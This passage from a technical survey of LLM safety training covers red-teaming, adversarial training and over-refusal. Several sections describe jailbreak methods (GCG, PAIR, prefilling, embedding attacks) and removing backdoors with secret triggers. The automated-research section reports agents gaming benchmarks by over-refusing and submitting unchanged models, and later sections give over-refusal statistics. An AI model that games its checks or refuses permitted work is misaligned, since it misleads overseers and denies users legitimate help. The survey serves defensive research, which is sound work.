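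Self-play can also stall if one model becomes much stronger than the other, since an attacker whose attacks all fail has no successes to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) addresses this by training the attacker before the two models train together.

### Why the training attacker overstates progress

An attacker used in training tends to repeat certain kinds of prompt, and the target model learns to recognise them. A fall in that attacker's success rate may show that the target has become better at recognising harm, or only that it recognises this attacker's prompts. Testing with a held-out attacker, whose prompts never enter the training data, can help distinguish the two. The held-out attacker should work differently from the training attacker and write new prompts against each version of the target, because its old prompts are only a static attack set.

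The following numbers are invented. They show how many of 100 harmful requests each attacker gets the model to answer.

| Model version | Training attacker (invented) | Held-out attacker (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 |
| After round 1 | 30 | 42 |
| After round 2 | 12 | 37 |
| After round 3 | 4 | 36 |

Harmful answers have fallen by 93% against the training attacker but by only 28% against the held-out attacker. Round 3 improved the result in the first column but changed the second by only one point, which is well within chance for 100 requests. The training has mostly made the model resist one attacker, and a fourth round against that attacker would probably be wasted.

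Liu and colleagues ran a real version of this test after self-play, using three attack methods. PAIR has another model refine a prompt over several attempts, AutoDAN uses optimisation to search for effective prompts, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation. The table shows the attacks' success rates before and after training.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
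| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Every figure improved, and separate judges scored these attacks, so the model had learned more than how to resist the attacker it trained against or score well with its training judge. But X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time. Self-play had used single messages, which may explain why it helped less against long conversations.

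A held-out attacker becomes a less reliable test the more developers use it. If they train on its successful attacks, it becomes another training attacker. Even using its score to choose between versions gradually fits the model to it. Developers therefore need another test that plays no part in training or in those choices, which human red-teamers can provide.

### Old data, varied attacks and when to stop

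Training only on the newest failures can make a model lose what it learned earlier, as when Llama 2 got worse at writing rhyming poems. Anthropic's online RLHF kept all its earlier comparisons, and MART's attacker trained on successes from both the previous round and the current one. There is no standard ratio of old data to new. A developer can test each version on ordinary tasks and on attacks from every earlier round, then include more of the relevant old data wherever performance has dropped.

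Variety is harder to maintain, because an attacker benefits from repeating a tactic that works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, because the defender learned to resist whichever ones became common. Deng and colleagues found that after repeated training on the same attack prompts, the defender began adding stray text to its refusals, which raised its harm scores. Writing new attacks each round reduced the problem.

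Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still worked, too few for another round of training. They suggested adding other attack methods or human red-teamers. Changing the attacker is reasonable at that point, since one attacker's failure doesn't show that the model is safe. It makes more sense to stop when new versions no longer resist several held-out attackers better than earlier ones did, or when helpfulness falls below an agreed limit.

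### Handing the cycle to AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents could do much of the retraining work. For each of ten failures, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and used the scores to plan its next attempt, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

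For each benchmark the researchers calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

so an improvement from 0.4 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closes two-thirds of the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. The best methods closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, 82% on deception and 26% on sycophancy. For all ten failures the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the selected methods carried over to larger models. Most also did better in Petri, a separate audit in which another model invents scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns.

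The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures where the researchers had offered ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents were also far cheaper, at about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher.

A further experiment showed that the result depended on having several tests. Chen and colleagues gave three teams of agents one jailbreak benchmark each. The median agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark, but the winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks their teams had not used. The agents also found that making models refuse more often was an easy way to score well. On one benchmark, methods that failed the check for needless refusals closed 80.1% of the gap,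 compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

The main checks missed some side effects. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them, including the jailbreak case, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The samples were so small that only a drop of about 11 to 13 points would have disqualified a method. Monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, which could score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

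This is strong evidence that agents can take over the search for a better training method when a developer already has good tests. It is weaker evidence about the attacking half of the cycle, because the jailbreak benchmarks were fixed, so no attacker adapted to the agents' improvements, and people had to choose and check the tests beforehand. The agents cannot work on failures that nobody has yet learned to measure. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had reported similar success in *A3* with an agent that uses fine-tuning to remove known failures, including one kind of jailbreak.

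Chen and colleagues also tried the process on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing the training data. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that same audit, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. The researchers didn't test whether such gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

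## Training against worst-case inputs and internal states

In MART and self-play, a language model writes the attacks, so the target learns only from the weaknesses that this attacker finds. Adversarial training in the stricter sense searches directly for the disturbance that does the most damage given the model's current weights, then adjusts the weights to resist it, and repeats this at every training step. Four of the best-known methods for language models appeared between February and July 2024. Two search for disturbances in the prompt, a third searches inside the network, and the fourth, circuit breakers, redirects internal states without a search. These methods are no longer the latest, but newer ones build on them, and their papers made some of the boldest claims about resisting attacks the models had not been trained against.

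### A minimum over a maximum

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) give the standard objective, which comes from research on image classifiers by Madry and colleagues:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) in D of [max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The weights are θ, the training set is D, the input is x and the desired output is y. The model is f_θ and the loss is L. The attacker may apply any disturbance δ in the set T(x) to the input. For an image, T(x) might allow a tiny change to every pixel. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on a plain input, 0.4 under one disturbance and 3.0 under another. The inner maximum is 3.0, and the outer minimization changes the weights to reduce that loss.

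With language models, the attacker usually has a narrower aim and searches for the δ that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. Making a refusal unlikely is not enough, because the model might write nonsense instead.

Work on image classifiers showed why training should search for new attacks at each step. A classifier trained on attacks computed beforehand learns to resist those attacks, but an attacker can compute new ones against the finished weights. Searching at each step gives some real robustness, but mainly to the kind of disturbance that T(x) allows, so a classifier trained against faint pixel noise may still fail on a rotated image. Early work on language models ran into the problem with precomputed attacks. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Jain and colleagues that trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with no attacker optimising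 against the model, and got negative results.

### Searching over text

Mazeika and colleagues developed Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which searches for attacks during training. It uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string by swapping one token at a time. The gradient suggests which swaps are promising, but GCG still has to try them because it can't move partway from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible strings of 10 tokens. GCG took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model.

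To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them as the model changes. Each training step draws eight prompts, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current weights, and then trains on them. Every 50 updates, the program resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The loss has three parts:

L = −log(1 − f_θ(t | x)) − log f_θ(t_refusal | x) + L_SFT

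In this formula, x is the attack prompt, t is the harmful text it is meant to produce, and t_refusal is a fixed refusal. The "away" loss, −log(1 − f_θ(t | x)), falls from 2.30 to 0.11 as the probability of the harmful text falls from 0.9 to 0.1. It can't go below zero, so it avoids the unlimited penalty that destabilised Bhardwaj and Poria's training. The "toward" loss, −log f_θ(t_refusal | x), falls as the refusal becomes more likely. L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and protects the model's other skills.

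Training Mistral 7B with R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Every other attack tested also succeeded less often against it than against Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "can confer broad robustness". But they also reported smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, and suggested that general robustness might require training on several attacks.

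It is less clear how much this training harms ordinary skills. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, *HarmBench* reports scores of 6.0 for the R2D2 model and 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. The circuit-breaker paper, which shares several authors with *HarmBench*, reports 6.0 and 7.6, a much larger gap. Xhonneux and colleagues found a problem that standard benchmarks had missed. The R2D2 model often refused harmless commands with the same grammar as its training prompts, but answered more politely worded requests, including harmful ones. Like the models in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, it had partly learned to react to the form of a sentence.

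### Moving the disturbance into embeddings

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. These numbers can change by any amount, so a program can follow the gradient directly towards a harmful answer instead of testing one token after another. The disturbed prompt becomes

E(v_1) + δ_1, …, E(v_n) + δ_n, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every i

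where E(v_i) is the embedding of the i-th token, δ_i is the disturbance to it and ε is the largest size allowed. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding and took 10 gradient steps. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), a later theoretical study, gives the same reason for using embeddings: strong jailbreak prompts are costly to find, while gradient search is fast.

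A perturbed embedding usually matches no real token, so training can cover attacks that no user could type into a chat window. But these attacks have to stay close to the original request, so they leave out others that a real user could try, such as recasting the request as a role-play or spreading it over several messages.

The method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses this loss, averaged over the training data:

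L = −log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) − log f_θ(y_u | x_u)

The symbol y is a stock refusal and ŷ the harmful answer. The last term trains on ordinary UltraChat prompts x_u and answers y_u. The middle term can fall without limit, so the researchers set cut-offs to stop it from falling too far. They also tried R2D2's bounded version, but could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful. A variant called CAPO drops the UltraChat data and uses a preference loss related to DPO, which limits how far the weights drift by comparing the model with a frozen reference model.

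Attacking one example takes 20 passes through the model, about 128 times fewer than the 2,570 for R2D2. The paper's headline figure of at least 299 times less computation is for whole training runs, and it assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* describes 500.

The team trained five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests, using GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. CAT considerably improved every model's average robustness, with some loss of general ability. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attack after training with CAPO, but PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. When the researchers repeated the CAPO fine-tuning without disturbances on Gemma, a small Google model, robustness did not improve. This is good evidence that the disturbances were responsible for the gains in robustness.

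Xhonneux and colleagues claim that robustness to embedding disturbances "can extrapolate" to text attacks, none of which appeared in training. This is evidence of robustness to a new method of attack, but weaker evidence for new subjects or styles of request, because the training and test prompts both came from HarmBench and shared its grammar. They left cases where the robustness fails to carry over, such as novel attacks, to future work.

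### Disturbing the hidden states

Small changes to embeddings stay close to the original wording. Hidden states (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) represent more abstract features of the text deeper in the network, so changing them there might mimic the effects of many different jailbreaks. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) hoped that training against such changes would remove the mechanisms that produce harmful answers instead of only suppressing them.

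They treat the model as two functions. The first, f, turns the prompt x into hidden states, and the second, g, turns those into an answer. The attacker looks for the disturbance δ, up to a fixed size, that minimises

L_attack = −log P(r | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(c | g(f(x) + δ)))

where r is a harmful answer and c a refusal. The defender minimises the same expression with r and c swapped, so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. The attack acts on four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. A further loss on undisturbed UltraChat conversations protects ordinary skills. For Llama 2 this was the usual fine-tuning loss. For Llama 3 it was a KL penalty on departures from the original model's predictions, which generally worked better.

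The jailbreak experiments combined disturbances to hidden states and embeddings. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Prefilling means the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal training with both disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
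| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Ordinary refusal training produced much of the improvement, except against PAIR. Adding the disturbances took nine times as many passes and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. With HarmBench's judge, PAIR's success rate against the original model was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the methods compared in much the same way.

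On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Disturbing embeddings alone had already reduced the success rate of PAIR to 3.0% and of the many-shot attack to zero, which left little room for the hidden-state part to help. An untargeted version, which steers the model away from refusing but not towards a specific harmful answer, was much weaker against GCG and prefilling.

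Sheshadri and colleagues claim better robustness to "unseen jailbreak and backdoor attacks". They ran the backdoor experiment, a particularly demanding test, on five models that an earlier project had trained to behave harmfully whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning with DPO did little to remove this behaviour, but adding disturbances to the hidden states worked on all five models. The researchers didn't need to know the triggers, although they still needed examples of harmful text. They say the results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the method removes the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour. The method was sensitive to the choice of data, layers and disturbance size, and they could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand.

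### Redirecting harmful processing

Circuit breakers are trained without an attacker. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that jailbreaks can take endless forms, but the model has to pass through similar internal states whenever it writes a harmful answer. If training makes those states useless, it shouldn't matter how an attacker reaches them.

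Their technique, representation rerouting, compares the hidden states of the model in training, h_new, with those of a frozen copy of the original, h_old:

L = c_s × max(0, cos(h_old(x_s), h_new(x_s))) + c_r × ‖h_old(x_r) − h_new(x_r)‖

The text x_s comes from a set of harmful exchanges, and x_r from a "retain" set of material the model should still handle normally. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. The first term reaches zero when the new states are at right angles to the old ones. At that point the model no longer continues its harmful answer and may produce incoherent text instead of a polite refusal. The second term penalises any change on the retain set. The weight c_s starts at its maximum and falls by half, while c_r rises from zero until the two are equal.

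An uncensored model wrote the harmful exchanges. The retain set contained UltraChat and XSTest prompts, plus extra refusals for Llama 3 to preserve its existing refusals. Training updated low-rank adapters (LoRA) and took 20 minutes on one A100, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2. The paper reported these attack success rates for Mistral 7B.

| Test | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
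|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did better only on GCG, the attack it was trained against, and on translated requests. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers lowered the average from 38.1% to 3.8%. MT-Bench scores fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3. The method also made a multimodal model far harder to attack through images and reduced an agent's harmful tool use.

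Zou and colleagues call the approach "attack-agnostic", the most general claim in any of the four papers. This is accurate in that the training data contained no jailbreaks, but they chose the training settings by checking performance on a static set of attacks from HarmBench's validation data. The method's robustness also depends on which harms it is trained on. When they trained on a single category of harm, robustness in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to it, and training on cybercrime carried over less well than training on a broad category of illegal activities. They also limited the claim to single-turn conversations, but even there Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached 100% success with a modified embedding attack.

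The paper also makes a rare direct comparison between retraining a model and monitoring it without changing its weights. Using the same data, the team trained a small classifier to read the original model's hidden states and stop the answer if they looked harmful. Across five tests on Mistral, the average ASR was 80.6% with no defence, 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with circuit breakers. Retraining did better, but most of the gain seems to come from using the internal states at all. The attackers in this test didn't know about the classifier, so it might do worse against attackers who did.

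### Combining text and embeddings

By 2025 researchers could test the earlier methods side by side. *MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks with embedding attacks by changing the set of allowed disturbances to

T(x) = {x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

where R(x) is a set of persuasive rephrasings of the request x. The program first picks a rephrasing, which is cheap to generate, and then disturbs its embeddings. The search therefore starts from a prompt that already resembles a jailbreak. Some training batches use the plain request instead.

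The paper counts a model as failing on a harmful request if any of the attacks succeeds, which is a stricter measure of robustness than an average across attacks. The last column below gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each version of Zephyr 7B accepted.

| Training | GCG | Rephrasing | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
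| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rephrasings only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped GCG completely but let through 65.0% of rephrased requests. Training only on rephrasings stopped nearly all rephrased requests, but GCG still succeeded 55.0% of the time. Each model was strong mainly against the class of attack it was trained on, much as the work on images would suggest. MixAT resisted both attacks well, although R2D2 and CAT resisted GCG better. MixAT's training included rephrased requests but no optimised suffixes, so only GCG was an unseen attack for it.

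*MixAT*'s results for PAIR contradict the earlier paper. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR broke R2D2 40% of the time and the CAT version of Zephyr 10% of the time, while *MixAT* found 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Differences that large are unlikely to be chance, even on a few dozen requests, so the way each team set up the attack probably matters. Neither paper's figures are enough on their own to rank the two methods.

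*MixAT* takes about as long to train as the embedding-only methods, but adding GCG makes training take eight times as long. Its advantage over earlier defences is smaller on some models than the abstract suggests. The abstract puts those defences above 50% on the stricter measure, but a released Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training scores 40% in the paper's own results. On Llama 3, MixAT blocked nearly all PAIR and rephrasing attacks, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model accepted fell from 98.0% to 40.0%, a drop few developers would tolerate in a general assistant.

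Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use a different internal disturbance to address refusals that depend on a small set of neurons. They find these neurons by comparing the model's activations on harmful prompts with those on closely matched harmless ones. They then switch the neurons off gradually, starting with the most important, while preference training teaches the rest of the network to refuse. Switching them all off at once would damage the model's other abilities and make refusals harder to restore.

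The paper reports improved robustness against a broad range of black-box jailbreaks, although the training data contained none. Success rates fell by up to 90% for some attacks across four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Attackers had little success even when they switched off three times as many neurons as before, and removing the model's refusal direction also worked less well. The threat model excludes attackers who fine-tune the weights.

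### Larger models and more computation

Nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness within six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied much more between families than within them, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

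Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the question more systematically in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They worked mainly with classification tasks, such as detecting spam, because even tiny models can do them well, which allowed comparisons across three orders of magnitude in size. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another that was more than 50 times smaller.

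With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attack examples to reach a given level of robustness. They were also often more robust to a kind of attack they hadn't been trained on. But processing each example took so much more computation that the larger models needed more overall.

Howe and colleagues then plotted, on logarithmic scales, the computation an attacker needed for a fixed success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training computation doubles the computation an attack needs. Every slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a developer would have to use four times as much computation on training to double the amount an attacker needs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.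 This extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested, and from tasks much simpler than refusing harmful requests.

More recent evidence from chat models is also mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation it takes to jailbreak three Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Attackers needed more computation against the larger models, but those models' resistance to jailbreaks did not necessarily improve to the same degree.

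## Checking whether the model refuses too much

Several of the models that best resisted attack in the adversarial training experiments also refused many harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues point out in *XSTest* (2023) that a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. A test made up entirely of harmful prompts can't detect over-refusal, because every refusal counts as a success.

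Developers therefore also need to test the model on prompts it should answer. Useful test prompts are harmless but look dangerous. Random user requests are a poor choice because models refuse very few of them.

### Three sets of harmless prompts

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten categories. All are single English questions that share vocabulary with dangerous requests, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) or steal a car in a video game. Another 200 prompts change a few words to make the request unsafe, which catches models that accept everything. Röttger and colleagues read the answers and marked each as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A wrong answer still counts as compliance, because the test doesn't measure accuracy. An answer that only suggests alternatives counts as a full refusal.

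In 2023, the largest Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning the model had learned to react to particular words instead of the whole question.

Automatic scoring missed many of these refusals. People classified 59.6% of Llama 2's answers as full or partial refusals, while GPT-4 classified only 36% that way. Searching for stock refusal phrases came closer, at 48.4%, but would also count "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" as a refusal.

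By 2024, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts. The researchers detect refusals in the full set by searching for stock phrases, and use GPT-4 to judge the answers to the hard and harmful prompts.

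Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more hard but safe ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. One version of GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of the hard safe prompts. A later version refused only 12.7% of them, but only 62% of the harmful prompts.

Refusal rates on the hard subset are much higher than a normal user would see, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that several leading models had already refused. This selection also tends to collect harmful prompts that the vote mislabelled as safe, since careful models refuse those too. The researchers estimate that fewer than 2% of the prompts in the full set are harmful, but the share in the hard subset is probably higher.

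Neither test covers harmless requests written like jailbreaks, such as an innocent question inside an elaborate role-play. WildJailbreak, a dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), has 78,706 of these for training and 250 for testing. Language models wrote them by combining harmless questions with tactics collected from real conversations with chatbots. The dataset also has harmful prompts in the same style, and plainly worded prompts, both harmful and harmless. One model judges whether a harmful request succeeded, and GPT-4 judges whether the tested model refused.

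The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples, with or without safety examples from WildJailbreak. In the table, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench measure general helpfulness.

| Safety examples added | Harmful jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 75.9% | 5.84 |
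| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 72.4% | 6.21 |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% | 73.9% | 6.06 |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 74.6% | 6.29 |

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts that were written like jailbreaks. XSTest barely detected the problem: refusals rose only from 8.4% to 10.0%. A developer who trains on jailbreaks should therefore include harmless prompts in the same style in both the training data and the test. In this experiment, adding them to the training data made the model only slightly less safe.

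### Over-refusal in recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model very rarely refuses appropriate requests on sensitive subjects. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table gives results without a system prompt and with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
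|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate of the four models but also the lowest safety score. These figures exclude the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its models, so users may have more requests blocked. They also can't be compared with the 91.0% of hard safe prompts that Claude 3 Opus refused on OR-Bench in 2024, because those prompts were chosen to provoke refusals.

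*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven models, credits OpenAI's model with avoiding both over-refusal and jailbreaks. The claim about jailbreaks is hard to reconcile with the model's score of only 54.26% for safety under attack on text prompts.

### How many wrong refusals are acceptable?

Even if a model rarely refuses harmless requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It correctly refuses 950 requests and wrongly refuses 9,990, so fewer than one refusal in eleven is correct. The same model would score very well on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

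Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be. If stricter training raised the refusal rates to 99% for harmful requests and 3% for harmless ones, the model would answer 10 harmful requests instead of 50, but would wrongly refuse 29,970 harmless ones. Preventing each harmful answer would therefore add about 500 wrong refusals. That is too many if the harm is an insulting joke, but probably acceptable if it is serious help with a biological weapon.

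The same reasoning applies to a single request. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of refusing a harmless one, refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H)

If H is 10 times C, the model should refuse when p is above about 9%. If H is 10,000 times C, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the policy can be sensible even if nearly all its refusals are wrong. Nobody can measure H precisely, but the formula shows why one threshold doesn't suit every subject.

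Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August cut by about 85% the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model. The blocks came from separate classifiers, which are easier to revise after release than refusals trained into the weights.

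Information about the user can also change p. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Most users therefore avoid the stricter threshold, but anyone flagged by mistake will face more needless refusals.

### Safe completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that lets the model give part of an answer, as well as answer fully or refuse. The method addresses a weakness in training that focuses on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered one technical request but flatly refused another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

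Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) much as in deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose among three responses. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational details, or refuse with a short reason and suggest alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where s is a safety score and h a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the policy has s = 0, and a minor one falls somewhere in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful and safe alternative.

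The reward is helpfulness (h) multiplied by safety (s), so helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation. For example, a question might have both legitimate and dangerous uses. With invented scores, a detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal is safe but almost useless, so it gets 0.10 (h = 0.1, s = 1). A general explanation gets 0.60 (h = 0.6, s = 1), so training favours it.

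OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour from judging whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing to judging whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model should still refuse to give even general information to a user who clearly states a wish to hurt someone.

#### Comparison with refusal training

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

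Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

The automatic helpfulness scores call for more caution. They rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and gives credit for safety advice or alternatives, which the new training also rewards. Much of the gain therefore reflects refusals that are more useful, and it doesn't show that the model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests.

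The failures also became less serious. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

#### Requests with good and bad uses

A general answer may be enough for a student but not for a vaccine researcher who needs the exact procedure. For the researcher, a safe completion is still a kind of over-refusal. Tests may also score safe completions differently. XSTest treats an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal, while OpenAI's scale can give the same answer 3 points out of 4.

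Partial answers can also reveal too much. In Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request about illegal drugs but then gave related practical details in an attempt to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately grades such cases strictly, and many of the answers discouraged drug use.

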